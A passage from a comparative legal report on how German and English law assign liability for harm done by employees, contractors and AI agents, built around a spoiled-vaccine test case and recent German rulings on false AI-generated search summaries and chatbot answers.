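# How German, English, American, Chinese and Korean law assign liability for harm done by employees, contractors and AI agents

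## The question, the terms and a test case

Liability for the acts of others is the branch of private law that determines when one person must pay for harm done by someone else. For example, a haulage firm's driver may injure a passer-by, or a roofer hired by a landlord may damage a neighbour's property. The person who did the harm normally owes compensation. Countries differ on whether the person or firm that assigned the task owes it too, and on what each side must prove. Firms now also give tasks to software that acts largely on its own, and judges and scholars in Germany, England, the United States, China and Korea are trying to apply rules made for people to that software.

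Lawyers in the five countries use some key terms differently, so this report gives them fixed meanings. The *principal* is the person or firm that assigns a task and for whose purposes it is done. The *helper* is whoever carries it out, whether an employee or an outside contractor. English-speaking lawyers often call the helper an "agent", which is easily confused with the software industry's "AI agent". *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, capitalizes the word when it has its legal meaning to keep the two apart.

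### Why one person pays for another's act

People are ordinarily liable only for what they do themselves. Making a principal pay for a helper's wrong is an exception, and judges have never settled on a single justification for it. In a 1965 case, the English judge Lord Pearce attributed the practice to "social convenience and rough justice", as quoted in Fairclough (2012), *The Catholic Child Welfare Society & Ors v Various claimants & Ors*. In 2012 Lord Phillips listed five considerations, which Law & Religion UK's *The Christian Brothers, child abuse and vicarious liability* (2016) reproduces: the employer is more likely than the employee to have money and insurance; the employee was acting on the employer's behalf; the activity was probably part of the employer's business; the employer created the risk by giving the employee that work; and the employee was to some degree under the employer's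 control. These can be summarized as control, benefit and ability to pay, to which economists add prevention.

Control is the most intuitive of the four. A principal that can tell the helper what to do, and stop the work, plays a part in what goes wrong. The argument is weaker for skilled helpers (hospital managers do not tell a surgeon where to cut) and weaker still for independent contractors, who decide how to do the job. AI agents strengthen the argument in one way and weaken it in another, because a firm can restrict software more tightly than it could any employee but may be less able to predict what the software will do within those limits.

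The benefit argument holds that whoever profits from an activity should also bear the harm it causes. English judges call this enterprise risk, and the UK Supreme Court used it as a final check on its result in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses (Appellant) v BXB (Respondent)* (2023). Oxford Law Blogs (2023) explains that an employer stands to gain when someone acts for it rather than for purely personal reasons, and should bear the corresponding burden. Taken alone, the argument would extend liability well beyond employees, because a shopkeeper profits from an outside electrician's work just as much as from that of the sales staff, and also profits from useful software.

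Alan Sykes argued in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) that principals are usually better able to pay for a loss than their agents. Principals tend to be wealthier, a firm with many helpers can spread the occasional judgment across all of them, and one insurance policy for the firm costs less to run than a separate policy for each employee. But in 2023 the UK Supreme Court refused to treat greater ability to pay as a reason to extend liability beyond its principled limits. Wealth may explain why a rule is convenient, but it does not identify which wealthy person should pay.

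Economists are mainly concerned with prevention. A technician with savings of 10,000 euros who might destroy goods worth 200,000 has at most 10,000 to lose in court, and so has too little reason to be careful. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) discusses this as the "judgment-proof problem". One remedy is to make a second party with some control over the technician liable, because that party will then act to reduce the risk. Sykes adds that where the principal cannot observe how carefully the helper works, instructions achieve little, and the principal has to rely on rewards and penalties tied to whether a loss occurs. Rewards and penalties do not work on software, so any deterrent must work on the people who build an AI agent, buy it or watch over it.

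### Whose wrong, and who must prove it

A victim can hold the principal liable in two ways. The first is for the principal's own carelessness, and Sykes gives the examples of a firm that knowingly hires an inept helper or supplies defective equipment. A firm is also itself at fault if it breaches an *organisational duty*, the duty to arrange its work so that outsiders come to no harm, even if nobody can identify which employee made the mistake. The second is for the helper's wrong. The strict form of this liability is *vicarious liability*, under which the principal pays for the helper's wrong however careful the principal was. In the version Sykes analyses, the victim may sue the principal, the helper or both, but cannot collect more than the whole loss. A principal that has paid may then have *recourse*, a claim to recover the money from the helper.

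Courts judge defendants by one of three standards. Under *fault liability*, the defendant pays only if it acted carelessly or intentionally, and the victim normally has to prove that. Under *presumed fault*, the court assumes the defendant was careless unless the defendant proves that it took due care. Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays whether or not it was careless, though a few defences usually remain, such as the victim's own carelessness.

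The difference between fault and presumed fault matters when evidence is missing. Suppose a customer slips on a puddle in a supermarket and breaks a wrist, and nobody knows how long the water had been there.

| Standard | The shop kept no cleaning record | A record shows that staff checked the floor five minutes earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Customer loses: no proof of carelessness | Customer loses |
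| Presumed fault | Customer wins: no proof of due care | Customer probably loses |
| Strict liability | Customer wins | Customer wins |

The puddle, the shop and the care expected of it are the same in every row of the middle column. The customer loses under fault liability and wins under presumed fault only because the burden of proof moves from the customer to the shop. Strict liability and presumed fault give different results only in the right-hand column, where the shop can show that it took the expected care.

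The standards also differ in how much a court must find out. Shavell points out that under strict liability judges need only measure the harm, while under fault liability they must also work out how much care was right and how much the defendant took. The standard named in a statute is a poor guide to who wins, because different standards can have much the same effect in practice. If judges hardly ever accept a defendant's proof that it was not at fault, presumed fault works much like strict liability, and so does a duty of care so demanding that nobody could meet it.

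Under presumed fault, once the victim shows that the helper did the harm while carrying out the task, the court assumes that the principal chose or supervised the helper badly. The principal can rebut this with *proof of due care*, meaning evidence of careful selection and supervision. Formally, the principal is liable for its own carelessness, even though the helper's act gives rise to the claim. Vicarious liability is strict for the principal, who is liable even without being at fault, but the helper must still have committed a wrong, which in most accidents means a careless one.

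All this belongs to *tort*, which Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, describe as the law that lets an injured party seek compensation even without a contract. Where the parties do have a contract, its terms come first. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that a contract between an AI provider and a user will often allocate the risk, and that matters get harder where there is none. A tenant whose lease promises cooling can hold the landlord to that promise, but the neighbour next door has only tort. Contract law has a separate question, *attribution*, which concerns when an order or statement produced by a helper or a program counts as the principal's own and so binds the principal. Attribution can settle whether a contract exists, but not who pays for a stranger's ruined goods.

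### AI agents, which nobody can sue

An *AI agent* is software that pursues a goal by taking actions through other systems, while a person approves few or none of the steps. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example in *AI and the Law* (2025) of a user who tells the software to plan a holiday. The software picks a destination, keeps to the budget and books flights and a room through a web browser, perhaps after negotiating the price with the hotel's own AI agent. A thermostat, by contrast, follows a rule that somebody wrote. Soder and colleagues stress that nobody programs an AI agent's path to its goal in advance, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. They divide autonomy into five levels, according to how much control the user keeps.

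The *operator* (many writers say "deployer") is the firm or person that puts an AI agent to work for its own purposes. The *developer* is the firm that builds the AI model or the agent product. Often several firms stand between them. The Law Commission mentions suppliers of training data, software houses that build a model into another product, and companies that merely package and sell the result. Any of these might owe a duty of care to an injured stranger.

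None of the five legal systems treats an AI agent as a legal person, meaning something that has rights and duties, can own property and can appear in court. Companies have this status because legislation gives it to them, and no legislation in the five countries gives it to software. For England, the Law Commission says directly that AI is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, reached the same conclusion in a text summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). For the United States, *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI systems cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit licences, and cannot be held liable because they have neither assets nor bodily freedom to lose. Wyoming allows certain organisations run through computer code to register as companies, and although the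 legal person there is still the company, the paper mentions this as a sign that personhood for AI might come one day.

An AI agent cannot commit a wrong, because a wrong is the breach of a duty and software owes none. It cannot pay damages either. This hardly affects a claim that the operator was itself careless, but it undermines vicarious liability, which presupposes a helper who did wrong. A court must either reject a vicarious liability claim or extend the doctrine to software by analogy, and some scholars favour extending it. *Employer's Vicarious Liability for Damage Caused by an AI Worker* (Gredka-Ligarska, 2025) examines whether this extension would be the best solution for the European Union and the United States.

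This debate reflects a worry about what the Law Commission calls "liability gaps", harms for which no person is liable. Its example is a household robot that passes every test and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can reconstruct. If everyone involved took all reasonable precautions, nobody breached a duty, and the family may get nothing. The Law Commission is not convinced that this problem is peculiar to AI. Human beings also cause harm for which nobody has to pay, and a gap needs filling only if it defeats the purposes for which courts impose liability. That seems right, but it is hard to apply because those purposes can conflict. The operator would have to pay for the robot's accident if liability were based on who benefits from its work, but not if it were based on blame.

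### The test case: spoiled vaccines

An operator runs a commercial building whose cooling plant has a separate setting for the night. One night the setting is wrong. The plant room overheats, the heat passes through the wall into the storeroom of the pharmacy next door, and by morning vaccines worth 200,000 euros are useless. The pharmacy owned the vaccines. It is neither a tenant nor a customer of the operator and has no contract with it. The wrong setting comes from one of these sources:

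- (a) an employee of the operator;
- (b) an outside maintenance firm;
- (c) an AI agent that the operator bought in and authorised to change settings.

A careful technician would not have chosen that setting, and the control system logged when it changed, so neither the mistake nor its effect is in dispute. Real cases may be less clear. The Law Commission observes that where nobody knows why an AI system produced an output, a victim may struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct.

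The operator chose a reputable product, limited the AI agent's permissions and read the logs once a week, but a nightly check would have caught the error. Versions (a) and (b) involve matching care: a qualified employee or an established firm, and the same weekly look at the records. The operator will argue that it took enough care in choosing and supervising. The pharmacy will reply that a weekly check is little use against a fault that spoils vaccines overnight. Who is right depends partly on what a nightly check costs and how often it would prevent a loss. It also matters who has to prove the point, because the operator holds the purchasing files, the permissions and the logs, while the pharmacy has only a warm wall and a fridge full of spoiled vaccines as evidence. Any claim against the developer, for instance because the product was defective, is a separate matter.

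The test case involves spoiled goods because claims for *pure financial loss* meet obstacles in several of the five systems that have nothing to do with delegation. Pure financial loss is money lost without injury to the claimant's body or damage to its property, as when the pharmacy has to close for a day and loses sales although every vial survives. Soder and colleagues list it among the harms that make tort claims over AI agents difficult. If the test case involved only lost sales, the pharmacy might win in one country and lose in another for reasons unrelated to employees, contractors or software. Using spoiled goods does make the victim's prospects look somewhat better, because many mistakes by AI agents, such as a botched booking or a false statement to a customer, cost people money without damaging anything, and those people may well do worse than the pharmacy.

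## Germany: a principal may escape by proving due care

In Germany an employer can avoid paying for an employee's mistake by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. The rule is in the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, or BGB), which took effect in 1900. Its drafters believed that nobody should have to pay without being at fault. According to Hacker's *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, they chose not to enact *respondeat superior*, the maxim that the master answers for the servant. They wrote a few scattered provisions instead, and judges have since moved far from the wording. Four provisions matter for the spoiled vaccines.

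| Provision | Whose conduct counts | When it applies | Can the principal escape by proving due care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 831 | The principal's own, which the court presumes to be careless | A helper who takes instructions harms anyone at all | Yes |
| Section 278 | The helper's, which counts as the principal's own | The principal already owed the victim something, usually under a contract | No |
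| Section 31 | A board member's or senior manager's, which counts as the company's own | That person harms someone while acting for the company | No |
| Section 823(1) | The principal's own | Anyone carelessly injures another's body, health or property | The question seldom arises, because the victim normally has to prove carelessness |

### Section 831 step by step

The victim must first show that a *Verrichtungsgehilfe*, a person the principal appointed to a task, caused the harm. To decide who qualifies, courts ask whether the principal could restrict the work, stop it, or set its time and extent. Employees qualify. An independent firm that decides how to do a job normally does not, although a self-employed person who takes orders like a member of staff can.

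The harm must also arise from carrying out the task, not merely from an opportunity the task provided. Section 831 covers a painting firm whose painter drops a ladder on a customer's piano, but usually not one whose painter steals the customer's watch.

The helper must also have acted unlawfully, which means injuring something that tort law protects, such as health or property, without a justification such as self-defence. The helper need not be at fault. A technician who loses all judgment in a sudden mental illness is not personally liable, but the employer can still be liable under section 831. In 1957 the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*), Germany's highest civil court, held in a tram accident case that a driver who follows every traffic rule does not act unlawfully, but that the tram company must prove the driver followed them.

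Once the victim has proved this much, the court presumes that the principal was careless in dealing with the helper and that this carelessness caused the harm. The principal can escape liability by rebutting either presumption.

Under section 831, a principal can escape liability by proving due care in choosing the helper, providing equipment and directing the work. Courts added supervision, reasoning that the helper must remain a good choice for as long as they stay. How much supervision is enough depends on the danger. An office clerk needs little, while courts have expected transport firms to check even experienced drivers regularly and without warning. The principal must prove due care regarding the individual who did the harm, so a firm that cannot identify that employee must prove it for everyone who might have been responsible.

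The principal's other defence is to prove that the harm would have happened even with due care. For example, a firm that never asked for references escapes liability if it can show that they would have been excellent.

If the principal proves due care, the victim is left with a claim against the helper, who is personally liable under section 823(1) for carelessness. Under labour court rulings, an employee who was only slightly careless can require the employer to cover the whole sum, and one who was moderately careless can require it to cover a share. The employer may therefore still pay, but only if the victim first identifies and sues an individual employee. Korea has a similar article, though its courts rarely accept the employer's proof.

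### How large firms escaped, and how the courts responded

Section 831 suits a master craftsman with three journeymen, but the owner of a railway with thousands of workers cannot select or supervise each of them. Early in the twentieth century the Reichsgericht, then the highest civil court, therefore let large firms offer a "decentralised proof of due care". The owner had to show care only in choosing and supervising the senior managers, who looked after the next layer down, and so on to the worker who made the mistake. If a foreman had supervised badly, the firm still escaped liability, because the foreman was another employee whom somebody had carefully chosen. This made it easier for a large firm to escape liability than for a craftsman who supervised the journeymen in person.

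Most commentators now reject the decentralised proof, and judges have made it much less useful to firms by developing other grounds of liability. One is breach of the organisational duty, which judges base on section 823(1). This duty requires a firm to assign responsibilities, issue instructions, provide enough staff and arrange checks. A firm that breaches it cannot defend itself by showing that it selected the foreman carefully.

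Courts also used section 31, which makes an association liable for harm done by its board and other representatives appointed under its constitution. They apply it to companies as well. Hacker reports that judges extended it to people who are not mentioned in a company's statutes but run part of its business on their own responsibility, such as senior employees, so that companies could not escape liability by proving due care. In 1967, for instance, the Federal Court of Justice applied it to the branch manager of a credit information agency.

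Under section 278, a principal that already owed the victim an obligation cannot escape liability by proving due care. A debtor answers for the fault of the people it uses to perform its obligation, including independent contractors, as if the fault were its own. The section applies only if the parties had some prior relationship. In the linoleum roll case of 1911, a woman in a department store asked to see some linoleum. The sales assistant carelessly set two rolls aside, and they fell on her and her child. She had not bought any linoleum, so there was no sale contract. The Reichsgericht held that her request and the assistant's response had created a preparatory relationship resembling a contract, with a duty to protect her health and property. Section 278 therefore applied, and the store had to pay however carefully it had chosen the assistant. The court said that the customer should not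 have to depend on section 831. In 1976 the Federal Court of Justice extended the idea to a child who slipped on a vegetable leaf while accompanying her mother in a supermarket. Since 2002 the Civil Code has contained an express rule on duties that arise before a contract.

For users of products, the Federal Court of Justice instead shifted the burden of proof. In the fowl pest case of 1968, a farmer had a vet vaccinate his hens. A few days later fowl pest broke out and killed more than 4,000 of them, because some of the vaccine contained live virus. The farmer had no contract with the manufacturer and could not have known what went wrong in its laboratory. The court held that once the victim proves that a defect arising within the manufacturer's sphere of control caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault, because it has the knowledge and the records. General proof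 that it had chosen its staff well was not enough.

A 1967 draft bill from the Ministry of Justice would have rewritten section 831 to make a principal liable, alongside the helper, for any intentional or careless wrong the helper committed in carrying out the task. The principal could no longer have escaped liability by proving due care, but the victim would have had a claim under it only if the helper was at fault, which section 831 does not require. Parliament never passed the draft, and a 2002 reform of the law of damages left section 831 unchanged.

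The judges' remedies made the reform less urgent, but they protect some victims better than others. Customers can rely on section 278, users of products on the fowl pest rule, and victims of a badly organised firm on its organisational failings. But if one employee's slip in a well-run firm hurts a stranger, the firm can still escape liability under section 831 by proving due care. The pharmacy in the test case is close to that stranger's position.

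### Whether software can be a helper

Hacker gives the example of a cleaning company that sends a robot to a customer's flat. The robot's neural network mistakes a table with a tree-shaped stand for a tree further away, so the robot hits the table and breaks a vase worth 500 euros. Nobody could have foreseen this particular error from outside. If a human cleaner had carelessly knocked over the vase, section 278 would have made the company pay. With the robot, the company is liable only if it was itself careless, and it may not have been. Hacker proposes treating AI agents as hybrids, neither people nor mere tools, and applying section 278 to them by analogy according to how autonomous they are. German judges may apply a provision by analogy if the statute has an unintended gap and the interests at stake are comparable.

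The wording of section 278 is an obstacle to applying it to machines, because it refers to the "fault" of "persons". In *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter*, Lohmann and Preßler argue that "fault" here never meant fault in the ordinary sense, because the contractual duty binds the principal and the helper cannot breach a duty it does not owe. On their reading, a judge asks whether the helper's performance fell below the standard of care that the principal promised, and can ask that about a machine as easily as about a nurse. "Persons" is harder for them, because every helper that courts have accepted under section 278, including partnerships, can hold rights and duties, and software cannot. But they find in the legislative history that the drafters cared about guaranteeing the principal's promise, not about whether a human carried it out. Opponents say that section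 278 cannot cover a cleaning robot because a robot is a thing.

The argument based on the promise is persuasive for contracts, since a customer who pays for a clean flat has no reason to accept less protection when the company replaces its staff with robots. It does not extend to a stranger, to whom the company promised nothing. Lohmann and Preßler themselves note that lawyers agree section 278 does not apply to tort claims.

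For the stranger, the question is whether section 831 can apply by analogy, since its wording also presupposes "another" person. In one respect it fits software better than section 278 does, because the helper need only act unlawfully, not carelessly. Whether a machine can act unlawfully depends on an old dispute about what unlawfulness is. On one view, any injury to a protected interest is unlawful unless something justifies it, so software that ruins a stranger's vaccines meets the test. On the other, an act is unlawful only if it breaks a rule of conduct. Such rules address people, so a court would have to compare the software's decision with what a careful person, or a well-functioning program, would have done. The 1957 tram ruling leans towards this second view, and a defendant could invoke it by proving that the AI agent chose a setting that any careful technician would have chosen.

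The principal's proof of due care would also have to be adapted for AI agents. A principal selecting an employee checks certificates, references and previous work. For an AI agent, it would check test results, experience in comparable installations and the limits the developer has published. Because a developer can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight, an agent's good record is weaker evidence of future behaviour than a person's. The operator would therefore have to show that it examined the version running when the harm occurred, and that it treated a major update somewhat like a new appointment.

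Employers supervise staff by checking samples of their work, because nobody can watch an employee all day and labour law would not allow it. Software can record every step an AI agent takes, and a second program can check each step against fixed limits at little cost. A court that applied the analogy might therefore expect much closer supervision of an AI agent than of a technician. Direction would include the permissions the operator grants. An operator that lets an AI agent choose any temperature when the plant needs only a narrow range has given bad instructions, much as if it had told a trainee to do whatever seemed best.

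Section 823(1) already requires anyone who uses a dangerous device to select, configure and monitor it with care, so critics consider the analogy unnecessary. But under section 823(1) the victim normally has to prove that the operator failed to take due care, whereas under section 831 the operator has to prove that it did take due care. Without the analogy, a firm that replaces a technician with an AI agent shifts the burden of proof to the people harmed.

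Three German proposals go beyond the analogy or avoid it. Gerhard Wagner, a private-law scholar at the Humboldt University in Berlin, argues in *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme* (2017) that liability should follow control. The driver of an ordinary car controls how it moves and should be liable for that, but the passenger in a self-driving car controls almost nothing, and the manufacturer determines how every car of that model behaves. As machines become more autonomous, responsibility should therefore shift from users to manufacturers, who are also the only ones able to correct a fault across the whole fleet. The principle identifies the party that liability can induce to take care, but it gives a less clear answer for AI agents than for cars, because the operator of an office AI agent writes its instructions, grants its permissions and decides how often somebody reads the logs. The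 operator and the manufacturer then share control, and a court must divide liability between them case by case. Manufacturers are also strictly liable under the EU's Product Liability Directive and its German implementation, which adds a separate claim.

Beckers and Teubner (2024), in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, want the operator to remain primarily liable. They aim to close the liability gap that opens when software causes harm although every human involved took proper care. For software agents, such as a program that gives investment advice, they would model the principal's liability on liability for human helpers. The law would give the software just enough legal capacity for its conduct to count as wrongful, and would measure its decisions against those of a "reasonable algorithm". If a decision fell short, the principal would be liable even if it proved due care. The software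 itself would have no assets and pay no damages. Different rules would apply in two other situations. Where people and software work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, as in some journalism, the members of the network would share the liability. Where many interconnected systems cause harm together, as in a stock-market flash crash, a fund would compensate the victims.

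This proposal would put the victim of an AI agent in a better position than the victim of a German employee, whose employer may still escape liability. Beckers and Teubner could reply that section 831 is the anomaly, as the drafters of 1967 thought. The "reasonable algorithm" standard would also be hard to apply in practice. Judges know roughly what to expect of a careful electrician because they have a century of cases and can imagine themselves in the job. For software they would depend on experts and comparison products, and if every product on the market made the same mistake, the comparison might excuse it. This problem does not arise in the test case, because a careful technician would have avoided the setting.

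Under fault liability, nobody is liable when everyone took due care, but how often this happens depends on how much care courts demand. German judges have repeatedly raised the standard when they thought a victim deserved compensation, and they can do the same for AI agents.

Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, compares human, animal and technical agents, all of which make decisions that affect others. Under section 833, the keeper of a pet is strictly liable for harm it causes, while the keeper of a working animal, such as a farmer's cow or a shepherd's dog, may escape liability by proving due care. Mayrhofer attributes the strict rule to a danger that nobody can fully control and that the keeper did not need to create. Human helpers pose no uncontrollable danger in this sense, so Mayrhofer sees no reason to impose that kind of strict liability for them.

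Mayrhofer also sees a risk that a victim with a good claim against a human helper cannot enforce it, for instance because nobody can identify the helper or the helper has no money. The remedy would be to make the business a guarantor of the helper's debt, so that the victim could sue the business directly without first pursuing the helper. The burden of proof would be reversed in the victim's favour for dependent helpers, while a business that used an independent helper could still escape liability by proving due care. Software owes no debt that a business could guarantee, so for technical agents Mayrhofer examines the manufacturer's product liability first and the user's liability for fault second.

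The comparison with animals separates two reasons for strict liability that the debate on AI often mixes up. An operator might have to pay because the software, like a pet, is unpredictable in a way that no care can remove, or because the operator uses it in place of staff. Only the first reason weakens as AI agents become more reliable. Section 833 also makes liability depend on who uses the animal and for what. Commercial users get the milder rule because the legislature thought a farmer needed the animal and a pet owner did not. Few people would now want to favour businesses over private users of AI agents for that reason.

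### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

While scholars debated liability for helpers, courts began deciding generative AI cases on a different basis. On 28 May 2026 a Munich regional court prohibited Google from repeating false statements in its search engine's AI summaries about two affiliated publishing companies (LG München I, 2026).

In January 2026 Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", and that search produced an "overview with AI". The overview answered yes, listed supposed features of the scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions and changing names to avoid detection, and advised victims on what to do. It linked the publishers to dubious companies they had no connection with. Its main source, a law firm's warning, was about other businesses and did not mention the publishers. The publishers' lawyers complained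 on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

Google argued that it merely displayed information from other websites. German courts treat a search engine as an indirect source of harm, which has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that this protection did not cover the AI summaries. The AI had evaluated the search results, arranged them under its own headings, reworded them and added claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges therefore treated the summary as Google's own statement.

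The judges also found that the Federal Court of Justice's reasons for sparing search engines did not apply to the summaries. That court had reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that an engine cannot check facts with millions of website authors. But people can manage without the summaries, and Google could at least have compared each one with the pages on which it relied. Google also objected that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges compared such users to people who read only a newspaper headline. If a headline makes a complete statement by itself, the publisher is liable for it, even if the article would have corrected the impression.

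The legal basis was section 1004 together with section 823(1), which allows the victim of a continuing interference, here with a company's right to its reputation, to demand that it stop. Such a claim does not depend on fault, and the judges mentioned neither section 831 nor section 278. They attributed the text directly to Google rather than treating the AI as Google's helper and asking whether Google had supervised it well, so there was no proof of due care to consider.

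The ruling is therefore stronger than the headlines suggested, because an operator cannot defend itself by showing that it chose a good model and tested it thoroughly. It is also narrower, because the publishers won only an interim injunction, not damages. To win damages under section 823(1), they would have had to show that Google was at least negligent, which would have raised again the question of what a careful provider does about errors it cannot predict. The publishers also lost on two minor points and had to pay a fifth of the court costs. The ruling comes from a court of first instance, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google had announced it would appeal.

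Two weeks earlier, a higher court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, had reached a similar result in a judgment that the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online. A beauty clinic's website chatbot had falsely told a visitor that the two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The clinic argued that an outside company had built the chatbot, that the training material contained only correct information, and that the software worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind the answer. The court held that the chatbot was merely a technical means of communication over which the clinic had sufficient control. It cited as evidence that the false answers stopped after the clinic responded to the complaint by having the chatbot reprogrammed with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court considered it irrelevant that nobody could explain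 the individual answer, because the decision to use the chatbot was a human one. The claim was again for an injunction, under the statute against unfair competition, and the court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, compares these two decisions with rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg in September 2025 and finds that they converge on one principle, that a firm using generative AI to communicate with the public is responsible for the output. That is a fair reading for statements, although companies do not lose every case about AI output. On 1 June 2026, LG Berlin II (2026) refused a perfume maker an interim injunction over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. The reasoning in these rulings would only partly resolve a case about physical damage. If a court treated an AI agent's change to a cooling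 plant as the operator's own act, it would not need to find a helper, but it would still have to find fault before awarding compensation.

### The test case under German law

In version (a), the employee who chose the wrong night setting is a helper under section 831 who unlawfully damaged the pharmacy's property while carrying out the task. The court therefore presumes that the operator was careless. The operator can show due care in selection by proving that the employee was qualified, and will cite the weekly look at the records as supervision. If due care required a nightly check, the operator cannot argue that the harm would have happened anyway, because a nightly check would have caught the error.

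The outcome therefore depends on whether due care required a temperature alarm. The burden of proof decides disputed facts, such as whether anyone read the records, but the judge decides how much care the law demands. A weekly check seems inadequate for a plant that shares a wall with other premises and can cause damage in one night, especially if a simple alarm would have been cheap. The operator will probably lose, and the pharmacy can also argue that the missing alarm was a defect in the operator's organisation. If the judge nonetheless accepts the weekly check, the pharmacy is left with a claim against the employee.

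The outside maintenance firm in version (b) is not the operator's helper under section 831, because it takes no instructions on how to do its work. Section 278 does not apply either, since the operator owed the pharmacy nothing before the accident. Under section 823(1), the pharmacy would have to prove that the operator failed to choose a competent firm or to react to signs of trouble. It is unlikely to succeed if the firm was established and the operator checked the records weekly. The pharmacy has a good claim against the maintenance firm, because the technician is that firm's helper and the firm must therefore rebut the presumption in section 831.

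The wording of section 831 does not cover version (c), so the pharmacy must rely on the operator's own carelessness under section 823(1). Much as in version (a), it can argue that the operator had no nightly check, no alarm and perhaps no limit on the settings that the AI agent could choose. But it now has to prove these facts, although the operator holds the evidence and German civil procedure gives no general right to search an opponent's documents. Courts ease this burden by requiring a defendant to explain internal matters that the claimant cannot know. If a court applied section 831 by analogy, version (c) would be decided like version (a). Under Beckers and Teubner's proposal, the operator would be liable however careful it had been.

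The pharmacy is also a neighbour, and German law protects neighbours more strongly than strangers. In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice held that a business whose emissions damage neighbouring property must prove that it took reasonable precautions. The case concerned a car whose paint was damaged by dust from a nearby foundry. Heat also counts as an emission, so the pharmacy could probably rely on this ruling in version (c), which would largely remove the difference between the technician and the AI agent.

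Under section 906, which courts extend by analogy to accidents, a landowner may owe a neighbour compensation even without fault. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice applied this to a couple whose roofer had accidentally set fire to their house, and the fire spread next door. The court held that the couple's care in choosing the roofer made no difference. On that reasoning the operator may have to compensate the pharmacy in all three versions, even for a contractor's mistake, although the "appropriate" compensation the law grants can be less than full damages. The claim requires the heat to have crossed from one property to another, so a visitor whose medicines spoiled in a bag inside the operator's plant room could not bring it.

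## England: strict liability for employees, ordinary negligence for machines

Unlike a German employer, an English employer cannot escape liability by proving that it took due care. If its employee carelessly injures a stranger, it must pay even if it hired, trained and supervised that employee carefully. Judges developed this rule case by case, and the claimant must satisfy two tests for it to apply, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2023. First, the wrongdoer must have been the defendant's employee or in a relationship "akin to employment" with it. Second, the wrong must be so closely connected with what the wrongdoer was authorised to do that a court can fairly treat it as done in the course of that work. American courts apply a test much like the second, called "scope of employment".

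### Three claims that failed

From 1968 until about 1984 Barclays Bank sent job applicants to a doctor, Gordon Bates, who examined them in a room at home. Many years later 126 claimants alleged that he had sexually assaulted them during the examinations. Bates had died, so they sued the bank, which had booked the appointments and supplied a report form with its logo. Two lower courts held the bank liable. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020) the Supreme Court reversed them, because Bates was in business on his own account. The bank paid him a fee for each report and no retainer, and he could refuse work, carried his own insurance and had other clients. Lady Hale accepted that the bank had decided what it wanted to know from each examination, but pointed out that a bank also tells its window cleaners and auditors what it wants. She held that the five policy considerations Lord Phillips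 listed in 2012 help only when it is doubtful whether the wrongdoer was independent, and that Bates clearly was.

In the second case, *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the wrongdoer was clearly an employee. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain, resented a disciplinary warning. When the company told him to send its payroll data to the external auditors, he did so, but kept a copy and later put the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues on the internet. More than 9,000 of them sued Morrisons. The Court of Appeal held the company liable and treated Skelton's motive as irrelevant. The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. Publishing the data was not part of his job, and it was not enough that the job had given him the opportunity. The court also considered it highly relevant whether he was acting on his employer's business or for personal reasons,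 and he was pursuing a vendetta against Morrisons.

In the *Barry Congregation* case (2023), an elder of the Jehovah's Witnesses, Mark Sewell, raped a member of the congregation at his home after a day of door-to-door evangelising. She had remained friends with him only because he was an elder and because his father, another elder, had told her that Sewell needed support. The trial judge awarded her £62,000 against the organisation, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award. The UK Supreme Court held that an elder's position was akin to employment, because the organisation assigned Sewell work that served its aims, had a procedure for appointing and removing elders, and placed them in a hierarchy. But the rape was not closely connected with that work, so the organisation was not liable. Sewell was not acting as an elder at the time and had abused his position as a close friend. It was not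 enough that she would not have been there but for his role as an elder.

Crown Office Chambers' *Supreme Court hands down its judgment in BXB* (2023) quotes a passage in which Lord Burrows, who gave that judgment, suggested that the two 2020 decisions reflected a concern that vicarious liability was spreading too far. All three claims arose from deliberate wrongs. The connection test causes the most trouble in such cases and rarely does in cases of ordinary carelessness. In a 1942 case, a tanker driver lit a cigarette while delivering petrol to a garage and threw the match on the floor. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held his employer liable for the explosion because he had been doing his job, only carelessly.

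An employer can also be liable for conduct it has forbidden. In *Rose v Plenty* (1976), a dairy had put up notices telling its milkmen not to let children help on their rounds. One milkman let a 13-year-old help anyway, and the child was hurt when the milkman drove carelessly. The Court of Appeal held the dairy liable because the milkman was still delivering its milk.

An employer is not liable if the employee did nothing wrong. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1998) a lorry driver crashed into a shop because an illness he did not know about had starved his brain of glucose. The Court of Appeal held that the driver had not been negligent, so the shop's owners recovered nothing from the employer. English law is harsher on employers than German law once an employee is at fault, but in a case like this, section 831 of the German Civil Code might have required the employer to prove due care.

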